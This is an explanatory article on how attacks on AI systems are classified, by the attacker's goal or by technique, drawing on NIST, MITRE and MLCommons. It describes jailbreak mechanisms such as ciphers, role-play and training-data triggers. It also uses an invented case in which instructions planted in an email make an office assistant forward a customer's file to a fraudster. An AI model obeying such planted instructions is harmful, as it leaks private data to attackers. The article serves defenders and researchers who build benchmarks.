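# Classifying attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal or by technique

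## What an attack taxonomy sorts and what it is for

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into named categories. Computer security has had such taxonomies for decades. Since chatbots and other systems built on large language models came into wide use, standards bodies, companies and researchers have written more of them for attacks on AI. Some sort by the attacker's goal, such as harming a person, copying a private file or stopping a service from working. Others sort by technique, such as asking a model to play a role, putting a request into code or hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. Many combine the two.

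The choice matters because people use the categories to report results. If a developer says a model withstood nine kinds of attack, that could mean it resisted attempts to cause nine kinds of harm or that it resisted nine attack methods.

### Names for attacks and their parts

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get a model to produce output that its safeguards would normally block. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. The injection is *direct* when the attacker is the user, and *indirect* when the attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. The user is often the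 victim of an indirect injection.

These everyday terms already sort attacks by different criteria. "Jailbreak" names an aim, getting past a restriction. "Prompt injection" names a weakness, and "direct" and "indirect" describe the attacker's access. One attack can therefore fit more than one of these labels. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a type of direct prompting attack, but later in the same document they list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. The inconsistency is understandable, because an attacker can get past a restriction by either route.

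A *technique* is a way of achieving a goal, described generally enough to cover many instances. Its *mechanism* is the property of the model or system that the technique exploits to work, and its *surface style* is how the attack looks on the page.

The difference is easiest to see in jailbreaks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a mechanism called mismatched generalization, in which a model's safety training is narrower than the training that gave it its abilities, so the model can understand some inputs that it has not learned to refuse. Ciphers, odd spellings and translation into a less common language all exploit that gap, though they look nothing like each other. Role-play relies on a different mechanism, competing objectives, in which the model's tendency to follow the user's instructions works against its safety training.

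Attackers can use the same technique for different purposes. In a jailbreak, the attacker encodes a request so that it falls outside what the model's safety training covered. In an indirect injection, the attacker may encode the planted instructions only to hide them. A category called "encoding" would include both attacks, even though a fix for one might not work against the other.

### The forwarded file

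An invented example will help distinguish the terms. An insurance broker gives its staff an AI assistant that can read the office mailbox, open customer files and send email. An outsider sends the office a message that looks like a routine note from a supplier but contains instructions for the assistant. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, it reads the message, treats the planted instructions as part of its orders and forwards a customer's file to the outsider, who uses the details to borrow money in the customer's name.

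The case is realistic enough. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that make an email assistant forward messages to an attacker's inbox as a known form of indirect injection. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text.

Before the attack, the broker could have written a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, with what access and resources, against which asset and for what goal. Here the attacker is an outsider with no account on the system and no knowledge of the model's inner workings. The attacker's only useful power is the ability to put text where the assistant will read it, which NIST calls resource control. The asset is the customer's file, and the goal is fraud.

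### Three meanings of "goal"

The attacker's goal in this case has at least three defensible descriptions. One is to borrow money in someone else's name, which is the end harm. Another is to see a file that the broker meant to keep private, which is a breach of confidentiality. Confidentiality is one of the *security properties* that a system should preserve, along with integrity (the system does what its owner intends) and availability (it works when people need it). A third is to get data out of the office, which is an intermediate step in the operation.

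Computer security researchers drew these distinctions long before language models existed. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) describe an incident as a sequence in which an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, obtains an unauthorized result and so reaches an objective. The objectives are broad aims, such as financial gain, political gain or the thrill of getting in. The unauthorized results roughly correspond to breaches of security properties: disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service, increased access and theft of resources. The actions are single steps, such as scanning, reading or copying.

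In Howard and Longstaff's terms, forwarding the file is a "copy" action that leads to disclosure and serves financial gain. It isn't stealing, because they use "steal" only when the owner no longer has the thing taken.

The usual word for the intermediate step is now *tactic*. The term comes from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, an intruder may want to obtain login credentials (the tactic) and may do so by copying them out of a computer's memory (the technique). A *procedure* is the specific way someone carried out the technique. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines tactics as "short-term, tactical adversary goals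 during an attack". Vulners' *Just what are “tactics”?*, a reposted blog entry, reasonably calls that definition "oddly recursive". The word "goals" is a bigger problem for newcomers, because a tactic such as obtaining credentials is only a step towards what the intruder ultimately wants.

Two writers can both say that they classify by goal and mean different things. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists breaches of availability, integrity and privacy (which most security writers call confidentiality) as attacker goals and objectives, and adds the enabling of misuse for generative AI. ATT&CK, by Strom and colleagues, lists the steps of an attack. A safety benchmark may sort what a model must not produce by *hazard category*, a class of harmful outcome such as privacy violation or violent crime. The forwarded file counts as a privacy compromise in the NIST taxonomy, as exfiltration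 (getting data out) in ATT&CK, and as a privacy violation or a fraud in the benchmark. The number of goals also changes with the level. NIST has four for generative AI, ATT&CK had nine tactics at its public release in 2015, and a list of harms can be any length.

| What the scheme sorts by | Where the forwarded file goes |
|---|---|
| End harm | Fraud against the customer; as a hazard category, privacy violation |
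| Security property | Confidentiality, and arguably integrity |
| Tactic | Exfiltration |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Mechanism | The model receives instructions and data through the same channel |
| Surface style | A routine business message |

Most of these rows can change without the others changing. If the outsider had sold the file to a rival broker, only the end harm would be different. If the outsider had logged in with a stolen password and downloaded the file, the harm, the property and the tactic would stay the same, but every row below them would change.

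The levels are not strictly ordered, though, because breaching one property can be an intermediate step in a longer operation. Vassilev and colleagues count model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's inner details by querying it, as a breach of privacy, but they also note that it is often a step towards other attacks.

Misuse is also an awkward fit, because it is neither a classic security property nor a particular harm. An attacker enables misuse by getting around limits the owner has placed on the system. NIST doesn't specify which limits, because the same methods tend to work across different kinds of misuse. It therefore puts a jailbreak for fraud and a jailbreak for weapons advice in the same category, whereas a list of hazards would separate them.

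### What makes a taxonomy good

Howard, at Sandia National Laboratories, and Longstaff, at Carnegie Mellon University, had a practical problem. Many organisations were collecting reports of computer break-ins, and nobody could combine the reports, because each organisation used its own terms. Before proposing a common language the two reviewed earlier taxonomies against six tests, which they took from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso:

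- The categories are mutually exclusive: an attack that belongs in one belongs in no other.
- They are exhaustive: every attack belongs somewhere.
- They are unambiguous: their definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where an attack goes.
- They are repeatable: different people, or the same person twice, put the same attack in the same place.
- They are accepted: they are logical and intuitive enough for others to adopt.
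- They are useful: sorting attacks this way gives some insight into the field.

Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on at least one of the six criteria, because a taxonomy only approximates reality. Their review of earlier attempts suggests where taxonomies are likely to fail.

Meeting one test can help a scheme meet another. A scheme that is not exclusive will seldom be repeatable, because two people will file the same attack differently where categories overlap. One list in the review had 24 terms, including viruses and logic bombs (code that lies dormant until some condition sets it off). A virus can contain a logic bomb, so the person classifying it has to guess which term to use.

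It is hard for an attack taxonomy to be both exhaustive and useful. Frederick Cohen grouped attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial. Howard and Longstaff agreed that many attacks fit exactly one of these categories, with exceptions such as an intruder who only wants more access, but they objected that so few categories provide little information. Longer lists provide more information but are never complete. Cohen himself published a list of 96 terms and held that it is impossible to create a complete list of what can go wrong with information systems.

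Exclusiveness also conflicts with the way people attack computers, because they use several methods at once. There are two common solutions. One is to break the attack into parts and put each part in a single category, though the attack as a whole then falls into several. The other is a tie-breaking rule. Howard and Longstaff ranked most of their categories of tool from simple to sophisticated and told the person classifying an attack to record only the highest one used. That makes the categories exclusive in practice but leaves the rest of what the attacker did unrecorded.

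Peter Neumann and Donald Parker drew up eight categories from real cases of computer misuse. Amoroso found them harder to remember than three simple threat types, but hard to dispute because they came from actual events. Howard and Longstaff thought that a careful list like this could meet the first four tests, by being exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous and repeatable, but would still have difficulty gaining acceptance if no logic connected its categories.

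After 28 years, most of the chain in their scheme still works well for the forwarded file, but the tool is hard to classify. The planted email might be an "information exchange", their category for tricking people into giving things away, but the outsider tricked no person. It might also be a "script or program", a file of commands fed to a process, but it is ordinary prose. Two careful classifiers could disagree without either being wrong. In this case, at least, the categories for results have aged better than the categories for methods.

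Incident responders have largely stopped insisting on exclusive categories. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for incident response teams, states that its categories are not exclusive and that an incident can fall under several of them. It also advises teams to use only the main categories when communicating with each other, because subcategories would cause confusion between organisations. Vassilev and colleagues also accept overlap, listing certain attacks several times because one technique can serve different goals.

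### Three uses

Whether a taxonomy is useful depends on what it is used for. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, told Cisco, his employer, that taxonomies help people organise what they know about attacks and communicate in a fast-moving field. Almost any shared list has these benefits, so they give little reason to prefer classifying by goal over classifying by technique. Three more demanding uses distinguish the two schemes better.

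One purpose of an attack taxonomy is to classify new attacks without needing a new edition. The category should also be useful to defenders. "Breach of confidentiality" will cover any future attack that leaks a file, but it doesn't indicate how to stop one. "Indirect prompt injection" suggests where to look for a defense, though the category was no help before the technique had a name. NIST's revisions give some idea of the pace of change. In November 2026, twenty months after the edition by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on AI agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them.

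A taxonomy can also support a *coverage claim*, a statement that a test or defence addresses a given share of a defined set of attacks. This requires a set that someone can count and categories whose members are similar enough that testing a few can represent the rest. If the supplier of the broker's assistant says that it has tested for data leaks, the broker does not know whether those tests included planted emails. If the supplier says instead that it has tested for indirect prompt injection, the broker does not know which harms the testers tried to cause. Strom and colleagues, who designed ATT&CK, call coverage of every technique in it unrealistic.

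The last use of a taxonomy is to find the attacks that fit a threat model. A defender knows, or can guess, who might attack, what access they have and what they want, and needs to turn that into a short list of attacks worth worrying about. The broker can probably rule out attacks that require changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because an outsider with an email account can't reach them. Planted instructions have to stay on the list as long as the assistant reads mail from strangers.

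## The case for organizing by the attacker's goal

People who sort attacks by goal start from what the defender could lose. The insurance broker with the AI assistant fears that an outsider will get a customer's file, that the assistant will give a client false information, or that it will stop working on a busy morning. On this view, a technique such as a cipher or role-play matters only for what it lets an attacker achieve. If a planted email and a stolen password would both give a stranger the same file, the broker would have to notify the same customer and cover the same loss in either case.

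Goals also seem to last longer than techniques. Attackers keep finding new ways in, so a list of techniques needs constant additions, but what attackers want from a computer system has changed little in decades. A defender who groups attacks by the loss they cause can file a new technique under an existing heading the day it appears, and can ask straight away how bad it would be.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues allows a rough test of this claim because it covers both predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI, the older kind, sorts or scores things, such as by recognising a road sign or flagging spam. Generative AI produces text, images and other material. The index at the front lists 15 distinct classes of attack for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, and only five classes appear in both. But all three attacker goals for predictive AI (breaches of availability, integrity and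 privacy) also apply to generative AI.

So the goals carried over much better than the techniques, partly because they are so broad. An integrity violation means forcing a system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce what the attacker wants, which probably describes many attacks that nobody has invented yet. Howard and Longstaff's old complaint that three-way schemes provide little information still applies.

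### How NIST gets from goals to techniques

In NIST's scheme, Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive from generative AI systems, then sort attacks by the attacker's objective.

| Objective | What the attacker is trying to do | Attack classes in the generative AI index |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Stop other people from getting timely use of the system | 3 |
| Integrity violation | Make the system work against its purpose and for the attacker | 6 |
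| Privacy compromise | Get restricted information that the system contains or can reach | 9 |
| Misuse enablement | Get around limits that the owner has put on the system's use | 1 |

The taxonomy places the attacker's capabilities between the objective and the technique. For generative AI, there are four: controlling some of the training data, controlling the model itself, querying the model, and controlling resources that the model will read. The taxonomy's diagram shows each objective at the centre of a circle, with the capabilities in a ring around it and each class of attack connected to the capability it requires. An attack can also be labelled by the stage of the model's life at which it happens and by how much the attacker knows about the system.

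With the broker's forwarded file, the assistant is a generative system, the objective is a privacy compromise, and the outsider's capability is resource control. The scheme therefore classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, and more narrowly as "compromising connected resources", in which a system leaks private information from something it can access.

Indirect prompt injection is also the best example of why sorting by goal is useful. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that attack availability by slowing a system down with pointless background work or stopping it from using a search tool. Others attack integrity by making the system summarise a document wrongly, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent product. Others leak a user's data. In the broker's office, these attacks would cause delays, a misled client and a data breach, and different people would handle each.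 A list with only one row for "indirect prompt injection" would group them all together.

The drawback of organizing by goal is repetition. The 13 classes of attack on generative AI fill 20 places in the index because four of them appear under more than one heading. "Prompt injection" appears under all four objectives. Each class keeps the same identifier wherever it appears, so some identifiers don't match their headings. For example, indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, a number from the availability series, even under the privacy heading.

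There is also a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which isn't a goal at all. It describes where an attack enters, such as through a model that a third party has tampered with before the victim downloads it. Cisco, which employed two of the taxonomy's authors, explains that such attacks are not a violation specific to a model and so do not appear in the diagram. They do appear in the index, with a number in the same series as the objectives. (The index has at least one acknowledged mistake as well. NIST's web page for the document by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the index's first page.)

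### The fourth goal

Misuse became a category of attacker goal with generative AI. A spam filter gives an attacker little to misuse because it returns only a label, but a system that writes can produce a scam letter or malicious code. NIST's January 2024 edition already had this category for generative AI, according to Cisco, and the 2025 edition kept it while rewriting and restructuring much of the material on generative AI techniques.

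In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define the goal of misuse by the barrier that the attacker gets around. In the Cisco article, two of the same authors describe it by what the attacker produces, as repurposing a model to create harmful content that supports cyberattacks. A criminal who uses an unrestricted model to write scam letters has misused it in the second sense, but under the first definition there was no attack because there was no restriction to get around.

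Misuse is also the category that the goal-based scheme divides least. The index lists only one class under it, prompt injection. That list is incomplete, since Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who retrain a model to remove its refusals and attackers who corrupt training data so that a chosen word later works as a universal jailbreak. Even a complete list would not distinguish ordinary jailbreaks from one another, so the authors classify those by technique. They separate jailbreaks found by a search algorithm, written by hand or generated by another model, and they divide the handwritten ones by mechanism.

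That is awkward for anyone who wants to use goals alone, because jailbreaks are among the most heavily studied attacks on language models.

### The draft on agents

Organizing by goal will probably face a harder test in NIST's next edition. The draft by Vassilev and colleagues, Special Publication 2400-102, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comments until 18 December. Its abstract is almost identical to that of the 2025 edition, but it replaces "AI" with "SI", which stands for "super intelligence" according to NIST's announcement. The new term suggests a larger break with the past than the draft's structure does, because attacker goals and objectives remain part of the hierarchy, along with types of machine learning, life-cycle stages, capabilities and knowledge.

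The main change is the attention to agents, which the 2025 edition covered in one short section. In that section, Vassilev and colleagues treated agents as generative systems that are open to the familiar attacks, with worse consequences because agents can act. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or take data out of its environment.

The draft's separate index for agents lets people who build or test them find and cite the relevant attacks without searching through the rest. It also shows the limits of using goals as the top level. The argument for goals was that defenders could file new attacks under old headings. NIST has kept attacker goals in its hierarchy, but when agents became important it added a separate list for them, just as it had earlier separated generative from predictive AI. The type of target seems to be at least as useful a starting point for classification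 as the attacker's goal.

### Hazard categories

NIST has a single category for misuse, but safety benchmarks divide it into many. AILuminate, released by the industry consortium MLCommons in December 2024, tests whether chatbots give unacceptable answers in twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two are sexual content and specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, where whether an answer is acceptable depends more on the product.

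These categories classify outputs, although they look like a list of attackers' goals and people often use them as one. A benchmark of this kind sends a prompt to a system and judges the response. If a novelist and a would-be murderer ask the same question about a poison and get the same answer, both answers rightly receive the same grade, because the benchmark measures whether the system gives out that kind of material.

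Some of the twelve categories don't require an attacker. A person who asks about self-harm may be the one in danger, and someone who follows bad medical advice usually hasn't attacked anyone. The categories also leave out losses that any security team would worry about, such as an assistant that has stopped working.

Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal is the right approach for a developer deciding what a model must never produce. The categories correspond to laws, company policies and areas of expertise, so a child protection specialist can write the standard for one and a weapons expert the standard for another. They also still apply when techniques change, since a dangerous answer is equally dangerous however the user obtained it. They don't describe methods of attack, for which MLCommons has a separate taxonomy.

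### Labelling jailbreaks by intended attack

Researchers who collect jailbreaks have more often sorted them by form than by goal. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (May 2026), Hossain, Ahad and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies mostly record what a jailbreak looks like or how someone generated it, not what the attacker wants. They say that without a link to concrete kinds of cyberattack, it is hard to diagnose where failures arise or to design defences for them.

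One paper they criticize is *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), in which Yu and colleagues sorted 448 handwritten prompts into types such as disguised intent and role-play. The complaint fits that paper well, but it fits *Do Anything Now* (2024) less well because Shen and colleagues did use a list of 13 forbidden scenarios. Hossain and colleagues reject that list as driven by policy rather than security, so the two groups agree on listing goals but disagree about which ones to list.

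Their own method starts with 125 plain harmful requests, or seeds, from a public dataset. They combined each seed with 912 sets of rewording strategies from a collection of jailbreaks, producing 114,000 prompts. To assign the goals, they gave six language models a list of cyberattack classes with some examples and asked each model to label every seed. Each seed received the label with the most votes. This produced 14 classes, including malware, phishing, data exfiltration and privilege escalation (gaining access rights one isn't supposed to have). Seeds that matched none of the predefined classes went into a catch-all class.

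The models voted on the seeds, not on the finished prompts. That is reasonable if rewording changes the form of a request but not its aim, as people who sort by goal believe. But it means that 114,000 labels depend on 125 votes, so one wrong vote puts 912 prompts in the wrong class.

The method's main check is agreement between the models, and the dataset includes the vote counts so other researchers can see which seeds caused disagreement. This agreement is weaker evidence than six voters might suggest, because all six are small open models, ranging from 270 million to about eight billion parameters. Two share the same Llama base model and another two come from Mistral, so some of the models' mistakes are likely to overlap. The paper's description of its method mentions human review before the data is used to train a prompt generator, but doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed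 with the vote.

When Hossain and colleagues ran the prompts through a small safety filter, it tended to pass reworded requests about planting backdoors, cracking passwords and escalating privileges as benign. It still flagged most of those about malware and data exfiltration. A developer could use this difference to decide which gaps to work on, and grouping the prompts by surface style would have hidden it. But 125 seeds across 14 classes is only about nine per class on average, so the filter may have been reacting to the wording of a few requests rather than to anything general about password cracking.

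The paper's ranking of strategies for each class needs similar caution because it relies on a score for the prompt's text. A rewritten prompt scores well if it stays close in meaning to the seed but looks less openly harmful, so a strategy can rank highly without getting any model to comply. The researchers separately tested prompts on four models, which failed to refuse between 41% and 71% of the time. A stricter automated judge found harmful responses in only 15% to 57% of cases. The researchers report these headline results by model, not by class of attack, so they don't show whether the attacker's goal made much difference.

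It is also unclear whether the 14 classes are goals. In MITRE's ATT&CK, privilege escalation and exfiltration are tactics, and phishing is a technique. Someone who asks a model for a phishing email presumably wants to use it to get a password, and then use the password to get money. Hossain and colleagues have usefully moved one step from the form of the request towards its purpose, but their classes still describe what people ask a model for more than what they hope to bring about.

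### Unseen motives and mixed attacks

Defenders can usually see what an attacker did but have to guess why. Vassilev and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by tying most of the attacker's objectives to properties of the system, such as privacy. If a customer's file has left a broker's office, the broker can record a privacy compromise without knowing whether the attacker wanted money, revenge or practice.

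The attacker's goal is harder to identify when an attack fails, because there is no result to go by. Some indirect injections show no visible aim even when they succeed, because the planted text only sends the system to another page, where the real instructions are. With jailbreaks, people with different goals may type the same words. A request for a phishing email could come from a criminal or from a company that wants to train its staff to spot one. A label based on the words records what someone asked for, which is often the best available evidence of their intent but doesn't establish it.

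Some attacks also have more than one goal. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on both integrity and privacy, in which injected instructions make a system work against its own user by gathering information and then leaking it. Such an attack can carry both labels, but the overlap makes attacks harder to count. If a company reports ten attacks on integrity and ten on privacy, the total could be anywhere from ten to twenty.

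The list of goals isn't fixed either. NIST added a fourth objective to cover generative AI, and agents may create a need for a fifth. Hijacking an agent currently counts as an integrity violation, which puts an assistant that summarises a report badly in the same category as one that runs a stranger's code. A defender may reasonably want to separate them. Even so, goals change slowly compared with techniques, since the move from predictive to generative AI added only one objective.

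### Goals and defences

The most serious weakness of organizing by goal is that knowing the attacker's goal does little to identify which defence failed. The 2025 document by Vassilev and colleagues is good evidence for this. Its top-level categories are goals, but its chapters on generative AI instead cover supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, each with its own mitigations. The chapter on indirect injection does sort attacks by availability, integrity and privacy, but it gives a single list of mitigations for all three. A defender's options against a planted instruction depend mostly on the fact that it was planted, rather than on the attacker's goal.

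Privacy attacks on predictive AI support the same conclusion. One defence, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a system's output. It protects against attackers who try to reconstruct training data or determine whether a particular person's record was in it. It gives no guarantee against attackers who copy the model, because it protects only the data. Several researchers have also reported poor results when using it against attackers who infer general facts about groups in the training data. The index lists all these attacks under the same goal, so a defender who knew only that an attack was on privacy could not tell whether differential privacy would help.

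People who favour classifying by goal can reasonably reply that some defences work whatever the technique. Vassilev and colleagues point out that current mitigations do not stop every prompt injection, and suggest that designers assume some will succeed and limit the damage. One way is to use several models with different permissions. If the model that reads the broker's outside mail cannot open customer files or pass instructions to anything that can, a planted email has no direct way to make it forward a file, however new the wording. To design such a system, the broker has to start with what needs protecting, here the customer files, and then work out what could reach it, so a taxonomy of goals is the natural place to begin.

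The same approach is harder for misuse, because developers often need to protect knowledge inside the model. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it, and either method would in principle stop both role-play and cipher attacks. But Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can recover supposedly unlearned material, and that filtering may make a model worse at recognising harmful content.

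## The case for organizing by technique

A tester who knows what to protect still has to decide which techniques to try. Suppose the supplier of the broker's assistant asks a tester to check that it won't reveal customers' files. "Privacy violation" describes the result to watch for, but the tester must also choose among many methods, such as planting instructions in an email, putting a request into code or asking the assistant to play a role. The choice can decide the outcome. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 attacks under one set of test conditions and found that their success rates against the same model could range from 0% to 94%.

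When a tester gets an assistant to leak a file, labeling the attack by its goal doesn't help the developer fix the problem, because the repair depends on the method. If the assistant obeyed instructions planted in an email, the developer could separate outside text more clearly from the user's instructions. If it answered an encoded request from a stranger, the filter probably needs to decode messages before checking them.

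### What hazard scores leave out

For the first version of its jailbreak benchmark, in October 2025, MLCommons measured how often models gave safe answers to plain harmful requests, then applied well-known jailbreaks and measured again. It reported the drop in safe answers, which it calls the resilience gap, for each hazard category and overall.

Those results left users with questions they couldn't easily answer. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which MLCommons calls version 0.7, gives two: which kinds of manipulation a model resists, and whether a model that fails under one hazard will also fail under others when the attacker uses a similar method.

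Hazard scores don't show which techniques a model is vulnerable to. In an invented example, two models each face 100 jailbreaks aimed at violent crime, half of them encoded requests and half role-play prompts. Model A resists every encoded request but fails on half of the role-play prompts, and model B does the reverse. Both fail 25 times, so they get the same score for violent crime, even though their developers need to fix different weaknesses. If next year's test has 80 encoded requests and 20 role-play prompts, then without any change to either model, A's failure rate falls to 10% and B's rises to 40%.

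Maple and colleagues worry about this kind of false progress. They add that well-known styles such as role-play tend to dominate informal collections of jailbreaks, which rewards developers for blocking a few familiar templates.

The same argument also counts against organizing by technique, since a score for role-play averages over hazards just as a score for violent crime averages over techniques. Maple and colleagues accept this, and they keep MLCommons's hazard categories for the harmful requests they start from and for grading the answers. They claim only that hazard categories can't also describe the attacks, and they seem clearly right about that.

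### From styles to explanations

Early catalogues of jailbreaks mostly recorded styles. Zhou, Sun and Meng's survey, *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, describes two of the better-known catalogues. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 jailbreaks into three strategies: pretending, shifting the model's attention and escalating privileges. Schulhoff and colleagues drew 29 techniques from more than 600,000 prompts entered in a global competition.

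*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) criticized existing lists of attacks as often ad hoc and lacking a theoretical basis. It orders techniques by linguistic level, from changes in spelling, through words and grammar, to meaning and pragmatics (how people use language in context). This is tidier than a list of tricks, but a theory of language doesn't explain why a model that refuses a plain request should comply with a misspelled one.

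In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tried to explain why safety training fails. They proposed two failure modes that NIST later used in its taxonomy: *competing objectives*, which role-play exploits, and *mismatched generalization*, which ciphers exploit.

The two explanations call for different fixes. A developer can address mismatched generalization by extending safety training to more kinds of input. That does little for competing objectives, where the model may understand the request. In that case, the developer has to change which objective takes priority.

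Wei and his co-authors also used their explanations to design new attacks, which they tested on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The new attacks outperformed existing jailbreaks and succeeded on every prompt in a set of unsafe requests from the models' own safety evaluations. Their success is the best evidence that mechanisms are worth classifying, because a catalogue of known styles gives little help in predicting the next one. It doesn't prove that the two explanations are correct, since an attack can work for a reason other than the one its designer had in mind.

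*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. This follows fairly directly from mismatched generalization, because a more capable model understands more ciphers and languages, so its safety training has more to cover.

### Later explanations

Later researchers have mostly kept Wei's approach but changed the list of failure modes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the two failure modes top-level categories and adds a third, lack of robustness, plus a "mixed" group for attacks that use at least two of the others. Zhou and colleagues complain that most surveys still describe how attackers carry out jailbreaks and say little about why the jailbreaks succeed. They collected 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers and sorted them by four weaknesses, each with its own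 defences.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Defences that Zhou and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | The request looks unlike most of the training data | Safety training in more languages and domains; detection of unusual input |
| Implicit patterns | The model repeats common human behaviour, such as deferring to authority | Training on examples of role-play and false authority |
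| Attention dilution | Long or distracting material draws attention away from the harmful part | Splitting up the input; monitoring the model's attention |
| Prefix dependency | The model continues what it has begun to write without reconsidering it | Checks during and after the writing of an answer |

The first two weaknesses come from training, and the other two come from how a model produces text. This distinction helps developers separate problems that need retraining from those that a check on the running system might catch.

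Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, apply similar reasoning to prompt injection. They hold the attacker's request fixed and identify six other things in the text that the attacker could change to make a model comply: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the model's apparent situation, and the form of the response. Each becomes a class, linked to a property of models and a type of defence. For example, faking the source exploits models' learned trust in the format of a conversation, and the matching defence is to keep trusted and untrusted text structurally separate.

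This scheme classifies the attack in the broker example by how the outsider wrote the note, for instance whether it gave the assistant a reason to forward the file. Damianakis and Psounis treat the route by which text arrives as a separate matter, so the same words would get the same label whether they came by email or a user typed them.

Two explanations have become three, four and six, but the lists overlap. All of them include input that safety training or filters don't cover well, under various names. Later authors divide much of what "competing objectives" covered into narrower categories, such as role-play, social pressure and control over the form of an answer.

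### The MLCommons taxonomy

The most systematic attempt to build a test around techniques is version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak work, published in February 2026. It provides a classification and a method for choosing attacks that later benchmarks can use. MLCommons stresses that it is not a benchmark release.

The whole tree classifies attacks by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt. Its four families divide into eight categories and then into seventeen "leaves", the narrowest level.

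| Family | What the attacker manipulates | Its two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording or spelling, while keeping the meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | The way the text is represented or packaged | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | The open instruction or role that carries the request | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
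| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of material within the prompt | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

The perturbation family shows how the lower levels work. Plain perturbations are edits a person makes by hand to one prompt, and they divide into changes to individual characters and to words or phrases. Transfer perturbations are meant for reuse on many prompts, and attackers usually find them by automated search. They divide into added strings and reusable paraphrases.

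Maple and colleagues set six requirements for the taxonomy, each meant to prevent a particular fault in a benchmark:

- *It covers prompts only.* If a test also included tampered training data, nobody could tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from the training.
- *Mechanism comes first.* The top level describes how a prompt gets past safeguards, whatever harm follows.
- *Each instance has one leaf.* A prompt that counts in two categories inflates the figures for coverage.
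- *Each branch has one splitting rule.* If a branch divides by intent at one point and by format at another, new attacks will fit in several places.
- *Categories contain attacks that people can run.* A label such as "indirect reasoning abuse" is too abstract to test.
- *The tree covers the major families.* A benchmark made up mostly of role-play would miss many real failures.

Maple and colleagues rated eight earlier taxonomies against this list. None met more than three of the requirements, while their own taxonomy met all six. This isn't surprising, since they wrote the requirements for their own purpose and most of the other authors had a different one. The list is still a useful account of what a benchmark needs. It is stricter than Howard and Longstaff's six tests because it requires categories of attacks that someone can run.

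The requirement that each prompt go in a single leaf has the largest consequences. When a prompt uses several methods, the person classifying it must choose the dominant mechanism and ignore the rest. Howard and Longstaff adopted a similar rule for the tools used in computer break-ins, with the same drawback. Attackers often combine techniques, and when no single one clearly dominates, Maple and colleagues leave the prompt out and reserve it for a future version. But the rule lets a benchmark report a failure rate for each category without counting any prompt twice.

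### Building the tree

Maple and colleagues drafted a tree from the top down, using existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge. They then worked from the bottom up, placing attacks from the literature on the tree. They flagged any attack that fitted two leaves or none, and any leaf that had become a catch-all. They usually fixed these problems by tightening a definition, and split or merged branches only if that failed. After every change, they placed all the attacks again.

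They alternated between a top-down check for obvious kinds of manipulation missing from the tree and a bottom-up check of whether real attacks filled each new branch. Their rule was to stop when every attack had exactly one place, every leaf had at least one real example, and another round changed nothing. They also wanted a tree small enough for a practitioner to use, which is a matter of judgement.

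When an attack fits nowhere in the taxonomy, the researchers first state what is new about it, then look for other attacks that use the same trick and try out a new branch. They keep the branch only if it helps explain how prompts manipulate models. They aim to add new leaves without moving old attacks, so that results remain comparable from year to year.

A single leaf of the taxonomy can still produce unlimited prompts, so the method sorts mechanisms into three tiers. Tier 1 contains the mechanisms on which MLCommons reports results. Tiers 2 and 3 are for broader research and later expansion. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the first full benchmark to use the taxonomy, includes attacks from all eight categories but not from all seventeen leaves.

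### What it excludes

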